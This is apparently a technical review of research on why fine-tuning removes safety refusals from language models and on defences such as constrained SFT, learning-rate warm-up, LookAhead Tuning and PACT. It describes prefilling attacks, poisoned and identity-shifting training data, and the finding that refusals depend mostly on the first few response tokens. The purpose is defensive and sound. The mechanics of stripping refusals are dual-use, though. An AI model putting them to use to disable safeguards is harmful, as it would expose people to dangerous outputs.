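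Suppose a model has two weights, which fine-tuning changes by $a$ and $b$, and the KL on dangerous requests is $\tfrac12(100a^2+0.01b^2)$. The model's refusals then depend strongly on $a$ and barely on $b$. Suppose also that the fit to the fine-tuning task depends only on $a+b$ and is perfect when $a+b=0.1$.

| $a$ | $b$ | Distance from aligned model | KL on dangerous requests |
|---|---|---|---|
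| 0.10 | 0 | 0.100 | 0.50 |
| 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.071 | 0.125 |
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.100 | 0.00005 |

Among the solutions that fit the task, the proximal penalty favours the middle row because it is closest to the aligned model. A KL penalty on dangerous requests favours a solution very near the bottom row, which is further from the aligned model than the middle row but has 2,500 times less effect on refusals. The top and bottom rows are equally far from the aligned model, but their effects on refusals differ by a factor of 10,000.

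Sensitivity is also uneven in real models, which have billions of weights. Guo and colleagues estimated the Fisher information separately for each weight matrix of a model before its safety training. The most sensitive direction accounted for 49% of the total along the top 64 directions for safety prompts, compared with 27% for science questions.

When the KL is sensitive to only a few directions among billions, a random step in the weights almost always misses them. Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026) calculate in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* that a random step of length $\eta$ in a space of $n$ weights raises the KL by only about $\eta^2\,\mathrm{Tr}(F)/2n$ on average, where $\mathrm{Tr}(F)$ is the sum of the sensitivities.

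Fine-tuning steps are not random, though. Springer and colleagues argue that even if the task gradient initially avoids the sensitive directions, the curvature of the task loss can steer training into them. Under their assumptions, movement along those directions grows at least with the square of training time, and the KL with the fourth power, so doubling a short training run could multiply the KL by sixteen. The result applies to an idealised form of gradient descent early in training. If the result holds, a proximal penalty slows this movement, but no more strongly in the sensitive directions than in any others.

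One remedy is elastic weight consolidation (EWC), a 2017 method by Kirkpatrick and colleagues for learning new tasks without forgetting old ones. It penalises changes to each weight according to that weight's Fisher information. The full Fisher matrix $F$ would have $n^2$ entries for $n$ weights, so EWC keeps only the diagonal, which ignores how weights act together.

The measured sensitivities can also go out of date. Guo and colleagues found that after fine-tuning on 100 benign examples, the largest sensitivity of the safety behaviour in one matrix of the last layer grew to 11.2 times its original value. A penalty based on the original $F$ would not reflect this change, but a KL penalty would, because it compares the actual outputs at every step.

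### Tests with harmful data

Lu, Sha and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Anchor*, trained a model on harmful examples while penalising the distance between its weights and the aligned model's. Between an early and a late measurement, the harmful score rose from 8% to 73%, while the distance fell slightly, from 0.90 to 0.88. The weights had moved around the aligned model rather than farther from it, similar to moving from the bottom row of the example to the top. *Safety Anchor* reports a similar result for distances between hidden states.

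Ordinary training on film reviews, without a penalty, moved the weights by more than 2. A limit loose enough to permit that run would easily have permitted the harmful one too. Perhaps the model could have learned the reviews with a smaller change, but distance alone did not show which model was dangerous. *Preventing Safety Drift in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that constraining either the weights or the activations alone is not enough, and proposes constraining both.

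Lisa has also done less well in other hands. Yi and colleagues tested it on Gemma-3-4B with film reviews and a growing share of harmful examples:

| Harmful share of the data | No defence | Lisa | Safety examples mixed into the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 34.9% | 13.1% | 3.1% |
| 10% | 51.0% | 26.8% | 16.7% |
| 15% | 53.0% | 36.5% | 24.2% |
| 20% | 54.1% | 43.3% | 32.7% |
| 25% | 53.8% | 44.5% | 37.5% |

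At a share of 25%, Lisa prevented less than a fifth of the harmful answers. Mixing safety examples into the user's data worked better at every share, so Lisa's alternation and proximal terms brought no visible advantage here. On Qwen2.5-7B, Lisa did better, averaging 21.8% harmful answers compared with 30.3% for mixing. Lisa had only 100 safety examples in these tests, compared with 10,000 in the original experiments, which may explain part of its weakness.

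A proximal penalty that fails against harmful data could still be adequate for a user who has none. Harmful examples, unlike benign ones, reward any change that makes the model comply, so training pushes the model towards one that fits within the penalty's limit. Yi and colleagues measured the cosine similarity between the gradients of the task loss and the safety loss, which is negative when reducing one loss increases the other. It was 0.02 for clean data, −0.05 when a quarter of the data were harmful and −0.16 when all of them were.

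The reply doesn't fully answer Springer and colleagues. A gradient similarity near zero means that the next small step does no harm, but they argue that later steps may. Benign fine-tuning does sometimes destroy refusals, whatever the initial gradients.

### Proximal penalties on clean data

Huang and colleagues did include runs on film reviews without any harmful examples:

| Training on clean SST2 data | Harmful score | Task accuracy |
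|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 34.6% | 95.3% |
| Alternation without a proximal term | 34.3% | 95.5% |
| Lisa | 34.9% | 95.1% |
| Proximal term without safety data | 31.4% | 88.2% |
| Penalty towards the fixed aligned model | 38.3% | 45.2% |

The model had a harmful score of 33.9% before fine-tuning, and ordinary training barely raised it, so there was little damage for Lisa to prevent. Using the proximal term without safety data gave a harmful score about three points lower than ordinary training but reduced accuracy by seven points, a poor tradeoff for a user with clean data.

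The last row is the closest to anchoring in the strict sense. The paper calls this baseline EWC but describes a plain squared distance, without the Fisher weights. Its accuracy of 45.2% is worse than guessing between two labels, which suggests that the penalty was far too strong or that training went wrong. The harmful score in this row is therefore weak evidence of what a well-chosen penalty strength would achieve.

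Another experiment used 100 benign Alpaca examples that other researchers had selected as especially damaging to safety. The harmful score rose from 33.9% to 34.6% with ordinary fine-tuning and stayed at 33.9% with Lisa, a difference of seven answers on 1,000 test prompts.

A more informative experiment would use a case where clean data do serious harm. Guo and colleagues report that training on 100 benign examples raised aligned models' rate of harmful answers from almost zero to as high as 85.7%. One could train such a model once with a proximal penalty and once with a KL penalty on dangerous requests, adjust the penalties until both versions perform equally well on the task, and then compare their refusals. If uneven sensitivity matters as much in practice as in the two-weight example, the KL penalty should preserve more refusals.

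## Why are the first response tokens protected, and how?

The first few tokens of a response matter far more for refusals than later ones, because an answer that opens with "I cannot" rarely goes on to comply. A KL penalty that weights every position equally gives these tokens no extra protection. Qi and colleagues (2024) found that safety training mainly changes these opening tokens, a pattern they called shallow safety alignment. They designed a fine-tuning loss, constrained SFT, that restrains change most at the first five tokens of the response.

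### The evidence for shallow alignment

Their first experiment used base models, which have had no safety training. They wrote the opening words of a refusal at the start of the answer, a technique known as prefilling, and let the model continue from there. The table gives the share of harmful answers on HEx-PHI:

| Prefilled opening | Llama-2-7B base | Gemma-7B base |
|---|---|---|
| None | 68.6% | 85.4% |
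| "I cannot" | 16.4% | 8.7% |
| "I apologize" | 14.4% | 14.1% |
| "I am unable" | 8.1% | 3.9% |
| "I cannot fulfill" | 5.4% | 2.7% |
| "I apologize, but I cannot" | 2.1% | 1.0% |

Without any prefilled text, the aligned versions gave harmful answers to 0% and 2.1% of the prompts. Prefilling five words therefore closed nearly the whole gap between a base model and an aligned one. In ordinary text, compliance rarely follows a refusal, so a base model can already continue a refusal properly, and safety training only has to make it start one.

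The second experiment measured where in a harmful answer the aligned and base models differ. A version of GPT-3.5 Turbo without its safeguards wrote harmful answers to the 330 HEx-PHI instructions, and Qi and colleagues computed KL(aligned‖base) at each token position. The divergence was much higher at the first few tokens than at later ones. Once a harmful answer is under way, the aligned model predicts nearly the same next tokens as the base model.

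The conference version of the paper adds the caveat that KL divergence measures difference, not safety, so the model's behaviour must be tested separately. Llama-2-7B-Chat produced harmful answers 42.1% of the time when the first five tokens of a harmful answer were prefilled, and 57.0% of the time when the first 40 were.

A short calculation shows why safety training can stop at the opening. The probability of a harmful response $h$ to a prompt $x$ is a product:

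$$\pi(h\mid x)=\pi(h_1\mid x)\cdot\pi(h_{>1}\mid x,h_1)$$

Lowering the first factor makes the product tiny even if the second factor stays at 1. The usual training does little to lower the second. People who write example answers don't begin with bomb-making instructions and then refuse. In reinforcement learning, a model that always opens with a refusal almost never generates a harmful opening, so it is rarely trained to recover from one.

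Young (2026) proves this intuition in *Why Is RLHF Alignment Shallow?*. The training gradient at a position equals the covariance between the expected harm of the finished answer and the gradient of the log-probability of the token at that position. Once the answer's harmfulness is settled, the choice of later tokens no longer affects the expected harm, so the covariance is zero and training changes nothing at those positions.

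### How harmless data disturb the opening

If refusals depend on a few tokens, a small change to those tokens can remove the refusals. When Qi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 harmful examples, the attack success rate (ASR) rose from 1.5% to 22.4% after two gradient steps and to 87.9% after six. The fine-tuned model's outputs differed from the aligned model's mostly at the first tokens.

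Purely benign data produced a similar pattern. Qi and colleagues measured gradients on Samsum, a collection of conversation summaries, and on SQL Create Context, which pairs questions with database queries. On both datasets, the first few tokens initially had much larger gradients than the rest. Safety and instruction training make a chat model very confident in certain friendly openings, such as "Sure, I'd be happy to help!", but the answers in a task dataset usually skip these and start with the content. For example, if the aligned model gives "Sure" a probability of 0.95 and the name that opens a conversation summary a probability of 0.001, the gradient of the cross-entropy loss is $-0.999$ on the score of the name and $+0.95$ on the score of "Sure". A later token that the model already predicts with probability 0.9 has a gradient of only $-0.1$ on its score.

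The damage came just as early:

| Training on benign data | ASR before | After 10 steps | After more than 600 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Samsum | 1.5% | 22.1% | 25.5% |
| SQL Create Context | 1.5% | 13.6% | 14.9% |

Ten training steps with 64 examples each cover about 4% of the Samsum dataset. Qi and colleagues hypothesise that the model over-generalises from these steps, so that learning to drop its usual opening on harmless prompts also disturbs the opening it uses on harmful ones.

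Fraser and colleagues found that training on a model's own answers did much less harm than training on human ones, which fits this account. A model's own answers begin with phrases it already tends to use, so they should not cause large gradients at the opening. However, the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the first tokens, because self-written answers are also more familiar at every later position. Fraser and colleagues attribute the harm more broadly to the newness of the content.

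### Deriving constrained SFT

Constrained SFT replaces the cross-entropy loss with

$$L(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\left[-\sum_{t}\frac{2}{\beta_t}\ln\sigma\!\left(\beta_t\ln\frac{\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}\right)\right]$$

where $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$ is the sigmoid function, and the constant $\beta_t$ sets how strongly the loss restrains position $t$. To find the gradient, write

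$$\Delta_t=\ln\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})-\ln\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})$$

for the target token's log-probability under the reference model minus its current log-probability. Because $-\ln\sigma(-z)=\ln(1+e^{z})$, the loss at position $t$ is $\frac{2}{\beta_t}\ln(1+e^{\beta_t\Delta_t})$. The derivative of $\ln(1+e^z)$ is $\sigma(z)$, so the chain rule gives

$$\nabla\!\left[\frac{2}{\beta_t}\ln\!\left(1+e^{\beta_t\Delta_t}\right)\right]=-\,w_t\,\nabla\ln\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t}),\qquad w_t=2\,\sigma(\beta_t\Delta_t)$$

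This is the ordinary cross-entropy gradient multiplied by a weight $w_t$. At the start of training, the two models agree, $\Delta_t$ is zero and the weight is exactly 1. As the target token becomes likelier than it was under the reference model, $\Delta_t$ turns negative and the weight shrinks:

| Target's log-probability has risen by | Weight, $\beta=0.1$ | Weight, $\beta=0.5$ | Weight, $\beta=2$ |
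|---|---|---|---|
| 0 nats | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 nat (2.7 times as likely) | 0.95 | 0.76 | 0.24 |
| 2 nats (7.4 times) | 0.90 | 0.54 | 0.04 |
| 3 nats (20 times) | 0.85 | 0.36 | 0.005 |

When $\beta$ is small, the loss is almost the same as in ordinary fine-tuning. As $\beta$ grows, the loss approaches $2\max(\Delta_t,0)$, and learning at position $t$ nearly stops once the target token is somewhat more likely than it was before fine-tuning.

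Constrained SFT slows the departure from the reference model but, unlike a KL penalty, doesn't reverse it, because the weight is never negative. In the earlier three-token example, compliance had become twelve times as likely, and the KL penalty pushed its score back down. If compliance is the training target, constrained SFT with $\beta=2$ still pushes that score up, but at only 1.4% of the ordinary strength.

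Qi and colleagues prove that for very large $\beta$ the loss at a position reaches its minimum only when the fine-tuned and reference models assign the same probabilities there. The proof assumes that every token in the vocabulary sometimes occurs as the target in the same context. Then no token can fall below its reference probability without raising the loss, and since probabilities add up to 1, none can rise above it either. But a finite dataset usually has a single target for each context, and any model that makes this target at least as likely as the reference model does reaches the same minimum.

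When the training data contain different targets for the same context, constrained SFT settles between the data and the reference model. Suppose the reference model uses two openings with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1, and the training data use each half the time. Ordinary fine-tuning moves the probability of the first opening to 0.50. Setting the gradient of constrained SFT to zero gives 0.53 for $\beta=0.1$ and 0.78 for $\beta=2$, so the stronger constraint keeps the model much closer to the reference. But the loss is computed only on the training examples. If they contain no dangerous requests, the loss does not directly penalize the model when it stops refusing such requests.

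For each training token, the loss needs only the reference model's stored probability for the target. Constrained SFT scales each token's gradient according to how far its probability has already moved from that stored value, whereas the plain log-ratio penalty scales down the task loss by a fixed factor.

Qi and colleagues also derive their loss from a reinforcement-learning problem with a separate KL penalty of strength $\beta_t$ at each position. They drop a divergence over the whole vocabulary to get a simpler bound. Their training loss is therefore related to a KL penalty but compares the models only at the target token.

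### Results on benign data

Qi and colleagues set $\beta$ to 0.5 at the first token, 2 at tokens two to five, and 0.1 at all later ones. The constraint acts on positions, whichever words stand there, while some later methods restrict only chosen vocabulary tokens. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat for three epochs on each of the three benign datasets and, separately, for 25 epochs on the 100 harmful examples. They also ran the loss with the same $\beta$ at every position. Each benign cell below gives the ASR followed by the task score, which is accuracy for GSM8K and ROUGE-1, a measure of word overlap with a model answer, for the other two:

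| Loss | Samsum | SQL | GSM8K | 100 harmful examples (ASR only) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 1.5% / 25.5 | 1.5% / 14.9 | 1.5% / 25.5 | 1.5% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 23.4% / 51.7 | 15.4% / 99.1 | 3.3% / 41.7 | 88.9% |
| Constrained, stronger at first five tokens | 3.2% / 50.1 | 3.2% / 98.5 | 2.0% / 37.4 | 4.6% |
| Constrained, $\beta=0.1$ everywhere | 3.9% / 51.7 | 3.3% / 99.1 | 4.0% / 39.4 | 86.2% |
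| Constrained, $\beta=0.5$ everywhere | 3.5% / 49.8 | 2.2% / 98.6 | 1.5% / 34.8 | 7.2% |
| Constrained, $\beta=2$ everywhere | 2.4% / 42.5 | 2.6% / 92.6 | 2.0% / 2.1 | 0.5% |

On Samsum and SQL, constrained SFT prevented most of the damage to safety while barely reducing task performance. The tradeoff was worse on GSM8K, where ordinary fine-tuning had done almost no harm. There, the constraint lowered the ASR by 1.3 points but lost about a quarter of the gain in accuracy. The results for Gemma-1.1-7B-IT are inconclusive because ordinary fine-tuning on the same datasets left its ASR below 3% in every case.

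Concentrating the constraint on the first tokens clearly works on harmful data. The weak uniform constraint fails completely, and the strong one ruins task performance. With $\beta=2$ on every token, GSM8K accuracy fell to 2.1%, from 25.5% before fine-tuning. Perhaps the model changed enough to lose its original way of solving problems but not enough to learn the new one.

The results differ for benign fine-tuning, where a uniform $\beta$ of 0.1 already lowers the Samsum ASR from 23.4% to 3.9%, almost as much as protecting the first tokens does. This setting is nearly ordinary fine-tuning, since a target has to become 2.7 times as likely before its gradient shrinks by 5%. Such a mild change to the loss is unlikely to explain so large a drop, which suggests that something else in the training prevented the damage.

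### How much is due to warm-up?

Unlike the ordinary runs, the constrained runs also used a learning-rate warm-up, in which the learning rate rises linearly over the first ten steps. Qi and colleagues added it because constrained SFT offers no protection at the start, when every weight $w_t$ equals 1. An appendix to their paper separates the effects of the warm-up and the constraint. The identity-shifting data in the last column are 100 examples that train the model to present itself as an absolutely obedient agent.

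| ASR after training Llama-2-7B-Chat | Samsum | SQL | GSM8K | 100 harmful examples | Identity shifting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, no warm-up | 23.4% | 15.4% | 3.3% | 88.9% | 79.5% |
| Ordinary, with warm-up | 3.8% | 3.3% | 2.9% | 89.4% | 44.8% |
| Constrained, no warm-up | 23.1% | 2.0% | 3.1% | 29.1% | 69.6% |
| Constrained, with warm-up | 3.2% | 3.2% | 2.0% | 4.6% | 8.1% |

Qi and colleagues conclude that warm-up helps but that most of the improvement comes from their constrained loss. The results for harmful examples support this, since warm-up alone did nothing. The results for benign data suggest the opposite. On Samsum, warm-up alone prevented nearly all of the damage, while the constraint alone prevented almost none. On SQL, either one was enough. When training already included warm-up, adding the constraint reduced the ASR by 0.1 to 0.9 points, at most three of the 330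 test prompts, and lowered accuracy on GSM8K by four points.

A user with clean data should therefore try a warm-up first. It costs nothing, needs no reference model and left the task scores unchanged.

The warm-up result supports the account of how benign fine-tuning does damage, even though it weakens the case for the loss. If the harm happens in the first ten steps, making those steps smaller should prevent it. The optimiser probably also plays a part. AdamW, which Qi and colleagues used, divides each weight's gradient by a running measure of its size, so the first step moves almost every weight by the full learning rate, whatever the size of its gradient. Large gradients at the first tokens therefore dominate the direction of that step without making it longer. With a warm-up, the model can learn the new openings in smaller steps, and the gradients shrink before the learning rate reaches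 its full value.

Two later papers fit this reading. *LookAhead Tuning* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) ran constrained SFT on Samsum with the same model, optimiser, learning rate and batch size, but its list of settings includes no warm-up. Constrained SFT produced 30.3% harmful answers and ordinary fine-tuning 30.9%, which is similar to the result without warm-up in the table. *Rethinking Safety in LLM Fine-tuning* (2025) reports that choosing a better learning rate, batch size and number of gradient steps cut unsafe answers after fine-tuning from 16% to about 5% without loss of task performance. It counted unsafe answers by keyword matching, which is unreliable on fine-tuned models, so the size of the improvement is less certain than its direction.

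### Tasks with one-token answers

Constrained SFT might hinder learning on tasks where the first token is the entire answer. For example, a model that labels film reviews outputs only "positive" or "negative", so the constraint covers everything it has to learn.

Judging by the weights, the harm should be modest. Suppose the correct label starts with a probability of 0.02 and has to reach 0.98. Its log-probability must rise by 3.9 nats. At the first token, where $\beta=0.5$, the weight is still 0.25 after that rise. The model learns more slowly but can learn the label completely, because the loss keeps falling as the label's probability rises. If the label were the second token, where $\beta=2$, the weight would fall below 0.001, and training might stall well before the probability reached 0.98. A short fixed phrase before the label could therefore matter more than the length of the answer.

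Lu and colleagues tested constrained SFT on two tasks with one-token answers, using Llama-3.1-8B, LoRA and poisoned data in which 10% of the examples were harmful. Accuracy was 93.1% on film reviews, compared with 94.6% for ordinary fine-tuning, and 89.4% on sorting news articles by topic, compared with 91.0%. The drop was larger for open-ended answers to general instructions, where the share of answers that a judge preferred to a reference model's fell from 43.9% to 33.6%, though that test had only 105 prompts. There is no sign in these results that constrained SFT does especially badly on one-token answers.

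### Protecting the opening through the data

If unfamiliar openings cause the damage, a developer can also make them familiar without changing the loss. Liu and colleagues' LookAhead Tuning does this in two ways. The "real" version adds to each training prompt the words "The answer begins with:" and then the first six tokens of the target answer. The model can copy these tokens from the prompt, so they produce little loss and only small gradients. The "virtual" version instead adds a fixed phrase, "Let's solve this problem.", to both the prompt and the start of every target answer, so the real opening of the answer comes several tokens later. Neither version changes users' prompts or needs a reference model during training.

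They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on the two benign datasets separately and used GPT-4 as the judge. For the prefilled test, they started each answer with three tokens of a harmful response. The table converts their safe rates into shares of harmful answers:

| Training | Samsum: plain / prefilled | ROUGE-1 | GSM8K: plain / prefilled | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 0.6% / 9.7% | 25.1 | 0.6% / 9.7% | 26.7% |
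| Ordinary fine-tuning | 30.9% / 69.4% | 52.7 | 3.3% / 53.0% | 42.9% |
| LookAhead, real opening | 5.2% / 50.6% | 51.1 | 1.5% / 39.4% | 38.2% |
| LookAhead, fixed phrase | 3.3% / 43.3% | 51.7 | 0.6% / 37.6% | 40.8% |

On ordinary prompts, the fixed phrase restored nearly all of the lost safety, but it lowered the task score by one or two points and increased training time by 2.6%. The exact wording mattered little, and even a string of random letters worked almost as well. Showing more tokens of the real answer made the model safer but often reduced its accuracy.

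Liu and colleagues also compared each fine-tuned model's outputs with the original model's on harmful answers to HEx-PHI. LookAhead Tuning reduced the KL divergence at the first four tokens, but at tokens five to eight the divergence was about the same as with other methods. This is the expected pattern if the method works by protecting the opening. However, they tested only one model, apparently without a warm-up. Qi and colleagues got a similar reduction on Samsum from warm-up alone, so it is unclear how much LookAhead Tuning would add to a well-chosen learning-rate schedule.

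The prefilled columns show damage that the first-token account doesn't cover. Every model starts with the same three tokens, so any difference must arise later. Before fine-tuning, the model recovered from a harmful opening about nine times in ten. After ordinary training on harmless summaries, it recovered only three times in ten. LookAhead Tuning preserved this ability much less well than it preserved ordinary refusals. Benign fine-tuning evidently weakens what little safety a model has beyond the first few tokens, and protecting the opening doesn't fully prevent that.

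Qi and colleagues tried the opposite remedy: they made the aligned model's safety deeper before anyone fine-tuned it. They trained Llama-2-7B-Chat to refuse 256 harmful requests, and in half of the cases the refusal came after up to 100 tokens of a harmful answer. To keep other behaviour stable, they mixed in harmless Alpaca prompts with the model's own answers. This training reduced the attack success rate from 42.1% to 2.8% when five harmful tokens were prefilled.

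The deeper model also withstood benign fine-tuning. After ordinary training without warm-up, its ASR was 2.1% on Samsum, 3.8% on SQL and 0.9% on GSM8K, about as low as with constrained SFT. Its GSM8K accuracy was 42.0%, compared with 37.4% for the original model after constrained SFT. Fine-tuning on the 100 harmful examples still raised its ASR to 55.2%. Since the preparation included ordinary refusals as well as late ones, some of the benefit may come from more safety training.

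### Are newer models still shallowly aligned?

Qi and colleagues took their measurements on Llama-2 and the first generation of Gemma, which are now old models. *ShallowDefend* (October 2026) still describes current alignment as confined almost entirely to the first few tokens, but it cites the 2024 paper by Qi and colleagues for this claim. More recent theory gives some reason to expect the pattern to persist. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) proves, under its assumptions, that both supervised fine-tuning and direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains on pairs of better and worse answers, change mainly the early tokens. *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) attributes the pattern to token-by-token training in general, because early tokens influence every later prediction and so receive stronger gradients. If these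 arguments are right, a newer model trained with the same objectives on the same kind of data should also have alignment concentrated in its first few tokens.

Safety training can also affect tokens beyond the first few. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) measured how strongly it suppresses the tokens of unsafe answers at each position in three models. Standard DPO had an average effect of 3.3 at positions 20 to 100. Training in stages raised this to 9.0 and made the models more resistant to prefilled harmful openings.

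*Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) inserted the tokens that normally open an assistant's turn into the middle of responses from models including Llama, Gemma, DeepSeek and gpt-oss. A linear classifier could tell harmful from harmless text by the hidden states at those tokens, even deep inside a harmful answer. This safety signal grew stronger as the response went on, but it was much weaker at the response's own tokens. A model can therefore represent the harm in what it is writing and still continue the answer.

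Depth also depends on the format of the answer. *ShallowDefend* trains a model to write an assessment of a request before deciding how to respond. The divergence between its aligned and unaligned models spreads over the assessment, peaks near the decision token and then fades. For such a model, constrained SFT with its original settings would strongly constrain only the first five tokens of the assessment and leave the decision almost free to change. The larger values of $\beta$ would need to apply where the model makes its decision.

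## Can the constraint be limited to words that carry refusals?

Aligned models refuse in a few phrases, so a developer could constrain only the probabilities of the tokens in those phrases and let fine-tuning change the rest to fit the task. *Few Tokens, Big Leverage* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) does this with a method called PACT (Preserving safety Alignment via Constrained Tokens). PACT constrains these tokens at every position in the response, whereas constrained SFT restrains change most at certain positions.

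### How PACT picks its tokens

PACT finds its tokens by comparing the aligned model with its base model. The aligned model first answers harmful prompts from WildJailbreak, a public collection. Both models then process these answers by teacher forcing, and each vocabulary token $v$ gets a score:

$$d(v)=\mathbb{E}_{x,t}\big[\pi_{\text{aligned}}(v\mid x,y_{<t})-\pi_{\text{base}}(v\mid x,y_{<t})\big]$$

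This is the average amount by which the aligned model makes the token more probable, over all prompts and positions. The $K$ tokens with the highest scores form the safety set $S$, with $K=50$ in the main experiments. Wang and colleagues list the top ten for four models:

| Model | Ten highest-scoring tokens |
|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | I, 'm, comma, or, Such, provide, can, cannot, but, assistant |
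| Gemma-2-9B-it | I, cannot, and, asterisk, your, is, purpose, helpful, fulfill, request |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | can, I, 't, that, request, with, fulfill, is, end-of-turn marker, assist |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | I, can, 't, request, that, fulfill, assist, with, or, provide |

The Llama lists contain every word of "I can't fulfill that request". But all four lists also include ordinary words such as "or" and "is". Averaging over positions helps explain why. In a 100-token answer, a token with a gap of 0.9 at one decisive position scores 0.009, while a comma with a gap of 0.05 at twenty positions scores 0.010.

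The method builds on earlier comparisons of base and aligned models. *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* (2023) measured how highly the base model ranked each token in an aligned model's answer. In *Nudging*, Fei, Razeghi and Singh (2024) used a similar test and found that the two models disagree mostly where the base model is uncertain. In one comparison, the base model gave its top choice a probability below 0.5 at only 11% of positions, but these positions included over 80% of the clear disagreements.

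That work mainly studied how models follow instructions. It found that alignment matters at only a few *positions*, which doesn't imply that it depends on only a few *words*. *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* examined the tokens that a base model rates as more likely than an aligned model does on harmful prompts. These were mostly formatting and punctuation, and the paper concludes that safety training shifts probabilities across the whole vocabulary.

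### Do refusals depend on these tokens?

To test whether the 50 tokens matter, Wang and colleagues changed their scores while Qwen2.5-7B was answering harmful prompts from JailbreakBench, and did the same with random tokens:

| Change at every position | ASR, safety tokens | ASR, random tokens |
|---|---|---|
| None | 33.5% | 33.5% |
| Add 5 to the scores | 0.5% | 35.0% |
| Ban the tokens | 41.5% | 34.0% |

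Adding 5 to the scores multiplies the odds of choosing a token from the set by $e^5$, about 148. If the set had a combined probability of 1%, it now has about 60%. The result agrees with the prefilling experiments of Qi and colleagues, in which a few words of refusal were enough to make even a base model refuse. But an increase this large would probably make the model refuse harmless requests too, which Yu, Chen and colleagues call over-refusal in *You Only Need One Single Token to Refine Safety Alignment*. Wang and colleagues do not report running this test on harmless prompts.

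Banning the tokens is the better test of whether safety depends on them, and it raised the ASR by only eight points. That effect is larger than it looks, because scores on this benchmark, JailbreakBench, run low. Elsewhere in the paper, models that gave harmful answers to about 95% of another benchmark, HarmBench, never exceeded 57.5% on JailbreakBench. If that is roughly the ceiling, the ban produced about a third of the possible increase. The results suggest that the model often found other ways to refuse, which Wang and colleagues conclude it fails to do, or that it wrote something too garbled to be harmful because it could no longer use "I" or a comma.

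It is also unclear how much safety training the tested model had. "Qwen2.5-7B" is the paper's name for the base model, and the aligned version had an ASR of only 3.0% on the same benchmark. If the test used the base model, it shows little about what the aligned model relies on.

Wang and colleagues also tracked the aligned model through poisoned fine-tuning on GSM8K and found that its average probability for the safety tokens fell along with its safety. This would happen whatever made the model less safe, because a model that refuses less often must give less probability to the words of a refusal.

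### What the penalty leaves free

PACT computes its penalty on the fine-tuning data. At each position of a response, it turns the two models' probabilities into distributions over the safety set alone:

$$\tilde p(v)=\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(v)\,d(v)}{\sum_{u\in S}\pi_{\text{ref}}(u)\,d(u)},\qquad \tilde q(v)=\frac{\pi_\theta(v)}{\sum_{u\in S}\pi_\theta(u)}$$

The penalty is the average of $\mathrm{KL}(\tilde p\,\|\,\tilde q)$ over the positions, multiplied by a penalty strength of 3. The weights $d(v)$ make the highest-scoring tokens count most.

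Wang and colleagues give a formula for $\tilde p$ but describe $\tilde q$ only as restricted to the set and unweighted. The denominator of $\tilde q$ is therefore an interpretation, but it is probably correct, because they normalise over the set when they compute a related quantity. Without the denominator, the penalty would also include $-\ln$ of the set's total probability, which is 4.6 nats when the total is 1%. This term would push the model towards these 50 tokens in every sentence. They report that the penalty stays small on task data, which is evidence against a penalty without the denominator.

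With the denominator, the penalty ignores how likely the set is as a whole. Suppose it contains only "I" and "Sorry", and "I" has twice the weight:

| First token of the answer | "I" | "Sorry" | Anything else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Fine-tuned model | 0.06 | 0.03 | 0.91 |

The fine-tuned model has lost nine-tenths of its refusals, but "I" is still twice as likely as "Sorry", so $\tilde q$ is $(0.67, 0.33)$ for both the fine-tuned model and the reference model. The weighted target $\tilde p$ is $(0.80, 0.20)$, so both models receive the same penalty of 0.044 nats.

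The example also shows that the penalty can be nonzero when training begins. The weights apply only to the reference side, so the penalty initially pushes an undamaged model to say "I" more often and "Sorry" less often, until "I" is four times as likely.

The gradient of the penalty is $\tilde q(v)-\tilde p(v)$ for the score of each token in the set and zero for all other scores. These values sum to zero, so the penalty can raise the scores of some safety tokens only by lowering those of others. Adding 5 to the scores of all 50 safety tokens, which cut the ASR to 0.5% in the intervention, would not change the penalty, and neither would subtracting 5. Lu and colleagues point out that a refusal requires refusal tokens to score higher than harmful ones, but PACT compares the safety tokens only with one another.

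The penalty can still help indirectly. Some ratios inside the set matter for safety, such as the ratio of "cannot" to "can" after "I". All token scores also come from the same final hidden state, so fixing the ratios among 50 tokens limits how that state can change. Wang and colleagues found that the average score of the safety tokens at the first four positions collapsed during ordinary fine-tuning but fell much less with PACT.

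The penalty could also constrain the total by treating all tokens outside the set as a single outcome, "anything else", and comparing the reference and fine-tuned probabilities without weights. In the example, the divergence is then 1.85 nats for the damaged model and zero for the reference model.

### A reference that does not see the prompt

A training answer in poisoned data may begin "Sure, here is how". The reference model's alignment is shallow, so it gives refusal words little probability after such an opening, and training the fine-tuned model to match it there would preserve little safety.

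PACT therefore runs the frozen model a second time, on the response so far but without the prompt. It mixes the two sets of scores:

$$z_{\text{mix}}=(1-c_t)\,z_{\text{full}}+c_t\,z_{\text{no prompt}},\qquad c_t=\sigma\big(I_{\text{fine-tuned}}-I_{\text{no prompt}}\big)$$

Here $I$ is the fraction of the safety set needed to cover 90% of the set's probability. It is small when a model concentrates that probability on one or two tokens and large when it spreads it across many. The mixing is at full strength for the first $N$ positions and then fades. The mixed scores replace the original reference scores in the penalty.

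The technique comes from *Alignment-Enhanced Decoding* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2024), which used it during generation to resist jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's refusals. Leaving out the prompt makes sense there because the jailbreak is in the prompt. In poisoned training data, however, the harmful text includes the answer, and the no-prompt version still contains the answer up to the current token. At the first token there is no answer yet, so the no-prompt distribution is the same for every training example.

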